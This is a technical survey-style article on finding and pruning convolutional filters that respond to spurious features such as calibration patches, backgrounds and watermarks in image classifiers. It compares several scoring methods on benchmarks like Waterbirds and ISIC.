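# Pruning Filters That Respond to Spurious Correlations

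## Shortcuts, filters and how reliance is measured

An image classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a picture. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which developers train by feeding them many labelled pictures and adjusting their numerical weights until the outputs match the labels. This procedure doesn't specify which part of a picture the output should depend on. If a watermark, a background or a piece of equipment happens to appear with one label in the training pictures, the network can learn to depend on it, and will then fail on pictures where that feature is missing or appears with a different label. One family of repairs made after training is pruning, in which an engineer looks for the internal parts of the network that respond to the accidental feature and removes them. In a convolutional network, long the standard design for images, those parts are usually filters.

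### A skin-cancer classifier and its coloured patches

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, contains a clear example. Many of its pictures include a colour calibration chart, which appears as an elliptical coloured patch. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) found patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. They trained the final layers of VGG16, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled everyday photographs), to separate malignant lesions from benign ones.

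Nauta and colleagues then edited the test images. Pasting a patch beside malignant lesions cut the network's sensitivity (the share of cancers it flags) from 0.886 to 0.191. Replacing the patches in benign images with synthetic skin cut its specificity (the share of harmless lesions it clears) from 0.999 to 0.788. Because a pasted patch might have covered something important, they also filled the same spots with synthetic skin, and the large drops did not appear.

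Some of the loss in sensitivity may not come from reliance on the patch. When the researchers retrained the classifier on images with every patch painted out, so that it could not learn the association, pasted patches still cut sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512. They suggest this happened because a patch was now unlike anything in the training data. An edited image can cause errors because it contains the shortcut or because it looks unfamiliar, and the test does not fully separate these causes.

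The patch is a shortcut, or spurious feature, because it predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what makes the label correct. The lesion's shape and colouring are core features because they are part of what the label means. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the running example of birds photographed on land or water. The background is a shortcut if the task is to judge the bird by its own characteristics, but a relevant feature if the task is to judge it by its habitat. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time on water, from those that data collection creates. The correlation between patches and harmless moles in ISIC seems to come from data collection, since nothing about a harmless mole requires a calibration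 chart.

Nauta and colleagues froze VGG16's convolutional layers, so any filters that responded to the patches had been learned from ImageNet. Training on skin images changed only how the filters' output affected the diagnosis. This matters for pruning because a filter can respond to a shortcut without having been learned from it.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

A group consists of the images that share a label and the presence or absence of the shortcut. Two diagnoses, each with or without a patch, make four groups, and in ISIC one of them (malignant with patch) is empty. Average accuracy is the share of all images that the network classifies correctly. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups.

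An average can hide large differences between groups. The skin classifier's specificity was 0.750 on the full test set, but 0.999 on benign images with patches and 0.537 on benign images without them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, report a similar gap for a network that classifies birds, which averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images but 60.0% on the worst group. Its training accuracy did not reveal this gap because the network had memorised the few exceptions to the shortcut and classified every training image correctly.

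### What a filter computes

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over a grid of numbers. At each position it multiplies every weight by the number underneath and adds up the products. Take a tiny image with a bright stripe down its right-hand side, and a kernel that subtracts left from right:

```
red channel      kernel      result
  0  0  9        -1  1        0  18
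  0  0  9        -1  1        0  18
  0  0  9
```

In the left-hand positions, the kernel covers only zeros, so the sum is 0. In the right-hand positions, the sum is (−1×0) + (1×9) + (−1×0) + (1×9) = 18, so a high value marks a step from dark to bright.

A colour image has three channels (red, green and blue), and the layer applies a separate kernel to each and adds the results. A filter is the full set of kernels, one per input channel. Suppose this filter's green kernel holds −1 in all four cells and its blue kernel holds zeros. A red stripe leaves the green channel empty, so the total is still 18. A yellow stripe is equally bright in red and green, so the total is 18 − 18 = 0. The filter therefore responds to the edge of a red object but not a yellow one. This is about the simplest way for a network to detect a coloured patch.

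The network usually adds a constant, sets negative values to zero and passes the grid on. That grid is the filter's activation map for the image and one channel of the layer's output. A layer with 64 filters outputs 64 channels, so each filter in the next layer needs 64 kernels. Deeper filters combine the outputs of earlier ones and can respond to textures, feathers or a stretch of water.

In ResNets, a family of convolutional networks whose names give the number of layers (ResNet18, ResNet50), researchers use "last-layer neuron" to mean a whole channel averaged down to one number. For a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels, ResNet18 ends with 512 channels of 7 by 7 values. It averages each channel over its 49 positions and passes the 512 averages to a final linear layer, which uses weighted sums of them to compute class scores. Averaging discards position, so the linear layer receives a single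 value per channel whether the channel responded to a patch in the corner or a lesion in the middle.

Each final channel of a ResNet combines the outputs of several filters, because skip connections carry a block's input past its filters and add it to their output. If a filter contributes 3 at some position and the skip connection contributes 5, the channel holds 8, and deleting the filter leaves 5. In ResNet18, three filters feed each final channel: the last filter of each of the two final blocks, and one on the skip path of the earlier block. Setting a channel's weights in the final linear layer to zero removes the channel's entire effect on the output, whereas deleting one filter removes only part of what the channel carries. In published studies, removing "neurons" may mean either operation.

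### The recurring test beds

Sagawa and colleagues built the most common benchmark, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Each image is labeled waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl) or landbird, and the background is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each kind is split evenly between land and water backgrounds. Researchers use the validation set to choose settings, so the even split makes methods easier to tune on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues expect tuning to be harder and noisier when the validation data share the skew of the training data.

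ISIC with patches is the natural counterpart. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, give these group sizes for the versions they used:

| Data set | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,518 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 185 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 55 | 642 |
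| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,037 | 642 |
| ISIC | Benign, no patch | 6,314 | 3,158 |
| ISIC | Benign, patch | 5,526 | 2,763 |
| ISIC | Malignant, no patch | 1,571 | 821 |
| ISIC | Malignant, patch | 0 | 821 |

The counts for Waterbirds vary slightly between papers (Sagawa and colleagues report 56 waterbirds on land). Le and colleagues created the last ISIC group by inserting patches into malignant test images, so the caution about edited images applies to it too.

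In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the label is hair colour (blond or dark) and the shortcut is the person's gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, a standard ResNet50 reached 94.8% average accuracy but 41.1% on the worst group. The cues to gender are spread over the same face and hair that the network has to examine, so they cannot be masked out like a background or a sticker.

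The fourth case comes from ImageNet. Many training pictures of the class "carton" carry a watermark in Chinese characters, usually near the centre. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that the VGG16 distributed with PyTorch uses those characters to predict the class. *Mark My Words* (2023) extends the finding beyond one class and one network. It placed watermarks at random positions in images and tested how well the class outputs of 20 pretrained models separated marked images from clean ones. Chinese characters were much easier to detect from these outputs than Latin letters, Hindi characters or numerals. A model built from a network pretrained on ImageNet may inherit this sensitivity along with the useful filters.

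### How reliance grows with the correlation

Le and colleagues varied the strength of the Waterbirds shortcut directly. They trained ResNet18 on sets of constant size and changed only the minority share, the percentage of each kind of bird that stands on the wrong background. At 50% the background carries no information about the label; at 0% it predicts the label perfectly. The test images paired the same birds with both backgrounds, so the gap within a pair isolates the effect of the background. Accuracies are in per cent and gaps in percentage points:

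| Minority share in training | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Gap | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98 | 98 | 0 | 83 | 84 | −1 |
| 25% | 99 | 95 | 4 | 90 | 74 | 16 |
| 5% | 99 | 78 | 21 | 91 | 46 | 45 |
| 0% | 99 | 34 | 65 | 94 | 22 | 72 |

Accuracy falls sooner for waterbirds than for landbirds, and the training set contains far fewer waterbirds. Accuracy on images with matching backgrounds stays high or even rises, so overall accuracy would hardly fall on a test set with the same skew as the training set.

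In the 0% row, accuracies of 34% for landbirds on water and 22% for waterbirds on land are worse than chance, but a network that used only the background would do even worse. This network classifies 99% of landbirds on land correctly, so if the bird had no effect, it would also label about 99% of waterbirds on land as landbirds and get only about 1% of them right. By the same reasoning, it would get about 6% of landbirds on water right. The bird must therefore influence the output, even though no training example paired a bird with the other background.

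Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, provide stronger evidence. Their ResNet50, again trained with no minority images, scored 38.4% on its worst group. It scored 94% on the same task when each bird was shown on a plain grey background, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. They also found that the class scores on Waterbirds are close to the sum of a contribution from the background and one from the bird. This makes repair by removal plausible, because if the bird's contribution is already there, removing the background's contribution should uncover it.

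Pretraining on ImageNet, which contains many birds, may explain part of this. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained a small ResNet from scratch on composite images, with an easy handwritten digit on top as the shortcut and a harder picture below as the core feature. When the two were perfectly correlated, the network scored 0% on its worst group. But a simple classifier fitted to its last-layer features, on data without the correlation, recovered the core feature well when the lower picture was another digit or an item of clothing. It recovered less when the correlation was perfect and the core feature was much harder to learn (cars against trucks). This also limits pruning, which cannot restore features the network has not learned.

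Comparisons between papers need care because average accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted. At the 5% share, the four accuracies in the table average 96% when weighted by the sizes of the training groups, as Sagawa and colleagues do, and 84% when weighted by the sizes of the test groups. Worst-group accuracy also depends on the training recipe. For an ordinary ResNet50 on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report 60.0% after long training, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights and 6.7% after a single pass through the data. Kirichenko and colleagues report 73.8% on their own rebuilt version of the dataset. A repair that reaches 75% would be a gain of about 68 points over the lowest of these figures and about one point over the highest.

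All of these figures describe whole networks. Finding where in a network the reliance occurs requires scoring individual units. One such score is Le and colleagues' s-score, the average share of a unit's heatmap that falls on the shortcut region.

### Why training favours the shortcut

Training rewards correct labels regardless of which features the network uses to predict them. The network therefore tends to rely on a shortcut that is simpler or less noisy than the core feature, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* explains, and a large network can memorise the examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

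*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a version of this for a small artificial problem. Each input is a long list of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ (the "exclusive or", XOR), so neither entry predicts it alone. The third entry is the shortcut, which matches the label by itself in all but a minority share λ of cases. The remaining entries are noise. A network with one hidden layer learns the task by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error.

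Early in training the weight on the shortcut grows exponentially. The weights on the XOR signal can grow at a similar rate, but the shortcut has a large head start, since it helps from the first step and needs no partner. Once the shortcut classifies the majority correctly and by a wide margin, those examples produce almost no error, and so almost no push to learn anything further. The weight w on the shortcut then changes at each step by roughly

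η · w · (1 − λ − p),

where η is the step size and p is the probability that the network assigns to the shortcut's answer. Growth stops when p reaches 1 − λ, the share of cases in which the shortcut is right. With a 5% minority that happens at 0.95. As the minority vanishes, the brake disappears. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem covers this extreme: accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and to 0% on the minority, even with as much data as would suffice to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

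The ResNet18 trained with no minority images scored above 0%, but it started from ImageNet features, while the network in the theorem starts from random weights. The composite-image network, which was also trained from scratch, fell to 0%.

For a minority share that stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and an idealised calculation rather than a proof. When the minority is large enough, the weight on the shortcut rises, overshoots and shrinks, and the network then learns the signal. The network still retains the shortcut, but in separate hidden units from the signal. This separation would be ideal for pruning, because deleting the shortcut's units would leave the signal's units intact. But the simulated networks had only ten hidden units and two clearly distinct features, and the theory does not guarantee that the 512 final channels of a ResNet18 divide as neatly.

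## Scoring filters when the shortcut is known

In the small networks that LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated, separate hidden units encoded the shortcut. To find out whether a larger network has such units, an engineer needs to score each filter. If the engineer knows the shortcut and can outline it in images, tag it or insert it, several scores are available, which require different annotations and fail in different ways.

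### What the weights reveal

A filter's weights determine what it computes, but you can't identify a spurious filter from its weights alone, because whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. For example, a filter that responds to printed characters detects a shortcut in a network that recognises cartons, but the same filter detects a core feature in a network that sorts photographs into watermarked and clean ones.

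The dataset determines whether a filter that responds to a shortcut is useful to the network. *B-cos Networks* (2022) describes a unit, number 341, that responded to text within or on top of images, such as watermarks. The unit's weights don't show whether such text predicts the label, but the 500 images that activated it most came from only a fraction of the classes, so a watermark is a good clue to the label in that dataset.

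A kernel's weights show the shape of the pattern it detects, at least in some networks. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) studied depthwise convolutions, which apply one kernel to each channel and mix the channels in a separate step. They trained a network to compress each kernel to a single number between 0 and 1 and rebuild the kernel from it, using more than a million kernels of each size. Varying this number from 0 to 1 produced about ten recurring shapes. Most were a bright centre with a dark surround, the reverse, or a derivative of one of these. The recurring shapes accounted for 97% of the kernels in a small ConvNeXtV2 and 57% in ConvMixer. Ordinary kernels from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet showed no discernible structure.

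Even a clear kernel shape doesn't identify the feature a filter detects. A centre-surround kernel responds to spots with higher values than their surroundings in whatever grid it receives. In a deep layer, that grid is the output of earlier layers, and the high values might correspond to feathers or ink.

Backdoors are a partial exception. An attacker creates one by adding a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and changing their labels, so that the trigger later forces the output the attacker wants. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) used only the network's weights to compute an upper bound on how much each channel's output can change for a given change in the image. The bound is the largest factor by which the channel's own weights can stretch their input, multiplied by the corresponding factors for all earlier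 layers. Channels in the same layer share the earlier factors, so they can be ranked by their own weights alone. Zheng and colleagues flagged channels whose bound was far above their layer's mean, with a threshold of three standard deviations in their tests on CIFAR-10 (a benchmark of tiny photographs). The bound correlated strongly with the channels' measured response to the trigger.

The bound probably singles out backdoor filters because a trigger is a small change that has to override everything else in the picture, which takes unusually sensitive channels. A water background fills much of the picture and needs no such amplification, so there is little reason to expect the bound to single out its filters. A high bound also shows only that a channel is sensitive, so an engineer has to suspect a backdoor before treating that sensitivity as a fault.

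### Overlap with a labelled region

The other scores all require running the network on images. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared each filter's activation maps with regions that people had labelled. Their images came from Broden, a collection with labels for 1,197 concepts, most of them drawn pixel by pixel. For each filter the procedure is:

1. Record the filter's activation map for every image.
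2. Find the threshold that the activations exceed at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the label mask and keep the area at or above the threshold.
4. Compare that area, M, with the region L that carries a given label, summing over images:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The intersection over union (IoU) is 1 if the two areas always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues call a filter a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeds 0.04, and name it after the concept with the highest IoU. The main difficulty with shortcuts is annotation. The method cannot find a concept that has no label in the collection, so someone would first have to outline the coloured patches in a set of skin images.

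Bau and colleagues had human raters check the names for an AlexNet (an early convolutional network) trained to recognise places. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic names did worse there partly because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns found in that layer.

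They also tested whether single filters match human concepts better than arbitrary mixtures of filters do. They replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures, using a rotation that preserves all the information, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This result gives some support for pruning filter by filter, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular shortcut has its own filter.

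The fixed threshold can make the method miss filters that detect backgrounds. In the Waterbirds test images, half the pictures have a water background. If the background fills four-fifths of each picture, water covers 40% of all pixels. A filter's thresholded area covers about 0.5%, so even if all of it falls on water, the IoU is at most 0.005 / 0.4, or about 0.013. This is below the 0.04 needed to pass, so even a perfect water filter would fail. By the same arithmetic, no filter can reach 0.04 for a concept that covers more than an eighth of the pixels.

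Gurkan, Arica and Yarman Vural (2025) object that high thresholds discard most of the area where a filter is active. They instead average the filter's activation over the labelled region, without a threshold, and then over all images that contain the concept. This allows a filter to have several concepts, which suits mixed filters (those that respond to both the shortcut and core features). But the score doesn't account for activation outside the region. A filter that outputs 5 everywhere scores 5 for every concept, and would rank above a filter that outputs 3 on patches and 0 elsewhere. Comparing the average inside the region with the average outside would avoid this.

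*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises a more basic objection to Network Dissection. Even in ResNet, only a small fraction of units exceed 4% overlap with any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. Overlap also doesn't show that the network uses the unit for that concept. Testing that requires removing the unit.

### The s-score

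To compute the s-score, Le and colleagues need a mask of the shortcut region for each image and a heatmap for each unit. The heatmaps come from Grad-CAM, a method that weights a layer's activation maps by their influence on a chosen output, adds them and keeps the positive part. A threshold turns each heatmap into highlighted and unhighlighted cells. For unit i and N images, the score is

s_i = (1/N) Σ_j (highlighted cells on the shortcut in image j / all highlighted cells in image j)

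Suppose a unit highlights 10 cells in one image, 8 of them on the coloured patch, and 12 cells in another, 3 of them on the patch. The shares are 0.8 and 0.25, and their average is 0.525. A unit whose heatmap always straddles the border between patch and lesion could have the same average, even though the first unit focuses on the patch in one image and mostly on the lesion in the other. Reporting the spread of the shares alongside the average would show this difference.

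Switching of this kind occurs in practice. Le and colleagues used 50 training images to score the last-layer neurons of a ResNet18 trained on ISIC, and found scores from 0.0 to 0.8 with an average of 0.40. Neurons with low scores (below 0.2) or high scores (above 0.7) consistently highlighted either the lesion or the patch, while those in between switched from image to image. Removing a neuron with a middle score would therefore also remove some of the response to lesions.

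The score also depends on which images are used, because an image without a patch contributes 0 regardless of how the neuron responds. Only 41% of the ISIC training images contain a patch, so a neuron could reach a score of 0.8 only if patch images made up most of the sample.

A score of 0 is also ambiguous, because Le and colleagues assign it both to a unit that highlights only the lesion and to a unit that highlights nothing. A low score can also be wrong, as with a neuron they show whose heatmap barely overlaps the patch but seems to follow its edge. Widening the mask by a few pixels would catch this neuron, but it might also count some cells that belong to the lesion.

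Unlike the IoU, the s-score doesn't penalise a unit for covering only part of the shortcut, so a unit can score highly on a large background without covering all of it. However, the score depends on how much of the picture the shortcut fills. Cells highlighted at random will score about 0.8 if the background fills 80% of the picture, but close to 0 if the shortcut is a small patch. ResNet18's average scores of 0.45 on Waterbirds and 0.40 on ISIC are therefore not directly comparable. On ISIC, 0.40 is probably far more than the patch's share of the picture. On Waterbirds, 0.45 may well be less than the background's share, in which case the average unit responds disproportionately to the bird.

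### Why transformers score low

Vision transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks, cut an image into squares and update each square's representation with information from all the others, a step called attention. Le and colleagues applied the s-score to the final units of one of them, ViT-B/16:

| Network | Data set | Worst-group accuracy | Average s-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ISIC | 37% | 0.40 |
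| ViT-B/16 | ISIC | 16% | 0.23 |
| ResNet18 | Waterbirds | 46% | 0.45 |
| ViT-B/16 | Waterbirds | 65% | 0.14 |

Le and colleagues suggest that the scores are low because the model uses attention, which combines information from the whole image, so few units respond to the shortcut alone. Their attention maps support this for ISIC. In the ninth layer, some attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) drew strongly on the coloured patch when they updated a square that showed the lesion.

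But the low scores don't mean that the transformer relies less on the patch. On ISIC, its worst-group accuracy is less than half of ResNet18's. In a two-dimensional plot of its final representations, images with the same shortcut status lie close together even when their diagnoses differ. The representations clearly contain information about the patch, but the heatmaps capture little of it.

Heatmaps are less direct in a transformer. A final ResNet18 unit is the average of one activation map, so Grad-CAM at the last convolutional block returns that map. A final ViT-B/16 unit has no such map, so Grad-CAM has to trace the unit's value back through attention to the patches of an earlier layer, which can blur or misplace the focus.

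A spread-out focus can't fully explain the average score of 0.14 on Waterbirds. If the background fills most of each picture, a unit that highlighted cells evenly across the picture would score high. The low average means that either most highlighted cells lay on the bird or many heatmaps were empty. The transformer's better worst-group accuracy on this data set fits the first possibility. So the Waterbirds score may partly reflect the model, while the ISIC score looks more like a limit of the heatmap method. Scoring the same units without heatmaps would help to separate the model's effect from the method's.

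### Correlation with the shortcut's presence

The simplest score without a heatmap uses one tag per image, which records whether the shortcut is present. The engineer averages each activation map down to one number and computes how that number correlates with the tag across the data set, usually with the Pearson coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. Nobody has to draw a mask, so the method also suits shortcuts without clear borders, such as gender in CelebA.

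The main error in scoring filters by their correlation with a known shortcut comes from the skew that created the shortcut. Consider a filter that ignores the background and outputs 1 for every waterbird and 0 for every landbird. In the Waterbirds training set, its output has a correlation of 0.87 with the presence of water, because 1,037 of the 1,092 waterbirds are on water and only 185 of the 3,703 landbirds are. Pruning the filters with the highest correlations would remove this one, even though it detects the type of bird, which the network should use.

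Computing the correlation within each label solves this problem. Among waterbirds alone, the filter's output is always 1, whatever the background. But the comparison then depends on the smallest groups. The Waterbirds data set has only 55 training images of waterbirds on land, so the estimate for that label will be noisy. In ISIC, no malignant training image has a patch, so the comparison is possible only for benign images. A balanced data set would be better, if one exists.

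### Paired images

If the engineer can insert the shortcut, each image can serve as its own comparison. Zheng and colleagues did this for backdoors with a quantity they call trigger-activated change. For channel k,

TAC_k = average over images x of ‖ F_k(x) − F_k(δ(x)) ‖

where F_k(x) is the channel's activation map for the image, δ(x) is the same image with the trigger added, and the bars give the size of the difference. The bird or lesion is identical in both versions, so a filter that responds only to core features should barely change. In a ResNet18 that Zheng and colleagues had backdoored, a few channels in some layers changed far more than the rest.

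The calculation needs the trigger but no region labels. A defender usually doesn't know the trigger, so Zheng and colleagues use the calculation to study backdoors, not to defend against them. An engineer who already knows that the shortcut is a watermark or a coloured patch doesn't have this problem.

*Mark My Words* also used paired images, scoring each unit on 998 ImageNet pictures and their watermarked copies. It measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen marked image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 means the unit doesn't separate the two sets. The final score is the larger of the AUC and one minus the AUC, because a unit that the watermark always switches off is as informative as one that it always switches on.

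The AUC and the paired difference can disagree. Suppose a unit outputs 2 and 9 on two clean images and 3 and 10 on their marked copies. The watermark raises the output by 1 both times, but the AUC is only 0.75 because the marked copy that scores 3 doesn't exceed the clean image that scores 9. The AUC measures how well the watermark stands out against ordinary variation between images, whereas the paired difference isolates the watermark's effect. But the paired difference grows with the scale of a channel's activations, so a channel with large values may rank high for that reason alone.

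*Mark My Words* found several units with scores above 0.95 in the last feature layers of ResNet18, DenseNet-161 and GoogLeNet. In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 class outputs were also sensitive to Chinese characters. The score requires only a number from each unit, so the 20 networks could include two transformers, ViT and BEiT. The score would work equally well on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a larger set of mostly inactive units.

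The same test can confirm a suspicion raised by another method. *DORA* (2022) looked for units that behaved unlike the others in their layer, and some of them seemed to detect Chinese or Latin text. Adding watermarks to otherwise identical images confirmed this. Neighbouring units that the search had not reported also responded to the watermarks, so a list of the most extreme units can miss others that are sensitive to the shortcut.

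Paired scores can mislead when the edit changes more than the shortcut. A pasted patch also hides some skin, adds a sharp border and may look unfamiliar, and a filter can respond to any of these. The control that Nauta and colleagues used, which fills the same spot with something neutral and subtracts the resulting change, helps here too. Waterbirds is easy to edit because its images are already composites, but changing the apparent gender of a face without touching the hair is much harder.

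### Contribution to the class score

All the scores so far measure how strongly a filter responds. A filter may respond strongly to a watermark but barely affect the class score, because later layers give it little weight. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) addresses this by dividing a class score among the units that produced it, working backwards from the output one layer at a time.

Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, use a version that counts only positive contributions. If unit i has activation a_i and connects to unit j in the next layer with weight w_ij, then

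R_i = Σ_j [ (a_i w_ij)⁺ / Σ_i′ (a_i′ w_i′j)⁺ ] R_j

where R is relevance and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a unit has relevance 0.8 and receives contributions of 6, 2 and −3 from three units below it. The positive contributions add up to 8, so the three units receive 0.6, 0.2 and 0. These again total 0.8, since the rule neither creates nor loses relevance. Adding up the relevance at all positions of an activation map gives one number for the filter.

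Yeom and colleagues wanted to make networks smaller. They computed each filter's relevance on a set of reference images, removed the least relevant filters and repeated this, retraining between rounds where there was enough data. The reference images need class labels but no annotation of any shortcut. After they removed 55% of the filters from a ResNet50 and retrained it to recognise scenes, its accuracy was 85.4%, down from 88.3% before pruning. The best of three other criteria (the size of the weights, the size of the gradients, and a Taylor estimate of how removal would change the error) reached 80.3%. For VGG16 on the same task, the advantage was only about one point.

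Relevance rankings also depended less than Taylor rankings on which reference examples Yeom and colleagues drew. In small networks trained on artificial data, they compared the 250 neurons that each criterion ranked most important across random draws. The lists overlapped by 93% to 94% for relevance and by 46% to 51% for the Taylor criterion. All the draws came from one distribution, so this result doesn't show whether the rankings would be as stable on images of a different kind.

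Later work has mostly kept to this aim. *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection* (2026) describes relevance-based methods for storing weights with fewer bits and for combining this with pruning. Removing a shortcut requires nearly the opposite choice of filters. If a network relies on coloured patches, its patch filters have high relevance on images with patches, so a method that deletes the least relevant filters will keep them.

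Relevance can still help if the engineer combines it with a score that identifies the feature. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* named each filter using Network Dissection, then averaged the relevance of all filters with the same name. A high rank for "water" in waterbird predictions would point to filters that both respond to the background and affect the answer. Naming errors would carry over, and a filter that responds to both water and birds would add its relevance from the bird to the score for water.

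The rule for positive contributions can also miss harmful filters. A patch filter in a skin classifier may work mainly by lowering the score for "malignant". It then receives no relevance for that class, however much harm it does. The engineer would also have to compute relevance for "benign", where the same filter may make a positive contribution.

The result also depends on what the reference images contain. A filter that responds only to patches outputs 0 on images without them, so the formula gives it zero relevance. If none of the reference images contain patches, Yeom and colleagues' criterion would therefore rank this filter among the first to prune, even if nobody had identified it as spurious. Pruning by this criterion would also remove a filter for a rare type of lesion that is absent from the reference images.

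## Finding candidate filters when the shortcut is unknown

Most of the scores above require someone to outline the shortcut, tag it or paste it into images, which an engineer can't do without knowing what it is. People can still look at the images that activate each filter most strongly and judge whether the feature they share belongs to the class. A program can also compare the filters' outputs on images that the network classifies correctly and incorrectly. Both methods produce candidates for removal, and each can miss shortcuts that the other would find.

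### Asking people what a unit detects

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked online workers to judge individual units of an adversarially trained ResNet50, an ImageNet network trained on images with small alterations chosen to cause errors. Heatmaps from such a network tend to follow recognisable objects. Altering an image to raise a unit's output also amplifies a visible cue, whereas in an ordinary network it would mostly add meaningless noise.

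The last layer has 2,048 units, too many to check for every class. Singla and Feizi therefore ranked the units by their average contribution to the class score. For class k and unit j,

m_kj = average of w_kj · a_j(x)

where a_j(x) is the unit's activation on image x and w_kj is the weight that connects the unit to the class. The average runs over the training images that the network assigns to the class. Workers checked only the five highest-ranking units per class.

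Five workers reviewed each pair of class and unit. One panel showed the images in the class that most activated the unit, along with their heatmaps and amplified versions, and another panel described the class. The workers then judged whether the unit focused on the main object, a separate object or the background. The pair counted as spurious if most of them chose a separate object or the background.

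The first study covered 232 classes, including the easiest and hardest for several models, and workers judged 160 of 1,160 pairs spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the procedure to the other 768 classes, where workers judged 468 of 3,840 pairs spurious. It reports a combined 630 spurious pairs out of 5,000 (two more than the sum of the separate counts), spread over 357 classes. For 15 classes, all five units were judged spurious. Five workers judged each pair, for a total of about 25,000 judgements.

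A majority vote can hide disagreement, since three votes out of five are enough. The extension included a separate check of whether the cue that workers saw in a few images also appeared in the heatmaps of the 260 or so images that activate the unit most, about a fifth of the class. The cue appeared for 96.5% of core pairs but only 86.8% of spurious ones. For the other 83 of the 630 spurious pairs, the few images that workers saw were a poor guide to what the unit does, so pruning on that evidence would be a mistake.

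### Sorting a class by its spurious units

Moayeri and colleagues, in *Spuriosity Rankings*, used the 630 labels to sort the images within each class. The spuriosity of image x for class c is

(1/|S(c)|) Σ_i (a_i(x) − μ_ic) / σ_ic

where S(c) is the set of units labelled spurious for the class, and μ_ic and σ_ic are the mean and standard deviation of unit i's activation over the class. Dividing by σ_ic stops a unit with large values from dominating. An otter in water ranks high and an otter on land ranks low, although nobody has labelled the backgrounds.

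Moayeri and colleagues tested 89 pretrained models on the ten highest- and ten lowest-ranking validation images per class, and accuracy was 10 to 30 percentage points lower on the low-ranking images. These images may also be unusual in other ways, such as having an odd camera angle, so the cue may not account for the whole gap. The gaps for individual classes had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models, so inspecting one network can suggest what to look for in another trained on the same data, although the engineer would have to locate the relevant units again.

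The rankings can also guide a repair that leaves the filters unchanged. Moayeri and colleagues retrained the last layer of five models on the 100 lowest-ranking training images from each of the 357 classes. The gap shrank by 10 to 20 points, and validation accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap. However, they used the same kind of ranking to select the training images and to measure the result, and they stopped training once the gap fell below 5%. The experiment shows that the bias can be reduced with little retraining, but it doesn't independently confirm that the labelled cues are shortcuts.

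The most important result for pruning is that 63.8% of the spurious features were also core features for another class. For example, one unit responds to flowers, which are a spurious feature for the monarch butterfly class but a core feature for the daisy class. Deleting the unit's filters would make the model worse at recognizing daisies. An engineer could instead zero only the weight connecting the unit to the butterfly class.

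Even that won't help with some errors. A unit that responds to car bodies is spurious for the class "car wheel", yet the models were on average 54.2 points less accurate on the wheel images where spurious cues were strongest. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to the car body being evidence for the car classes, which then score higher than "car wheel". Removing the unit's contribution to "car wheel" would make this worse. Many of these images contain several objects, so the label may be at fault.

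The method also works on small data sets. Moayeri and colleagues kept the units of the adversarially trained ImageNet network and fitted only a new last layer. On Waterbirds, they found units that respond only to the background. On CelebA, they found units whose heatmaps covered the face. The images that activated these units most differed in skin colour from those that activated them least, and skin colour is a possible shortcut that the benchmark's group labels don't cover.

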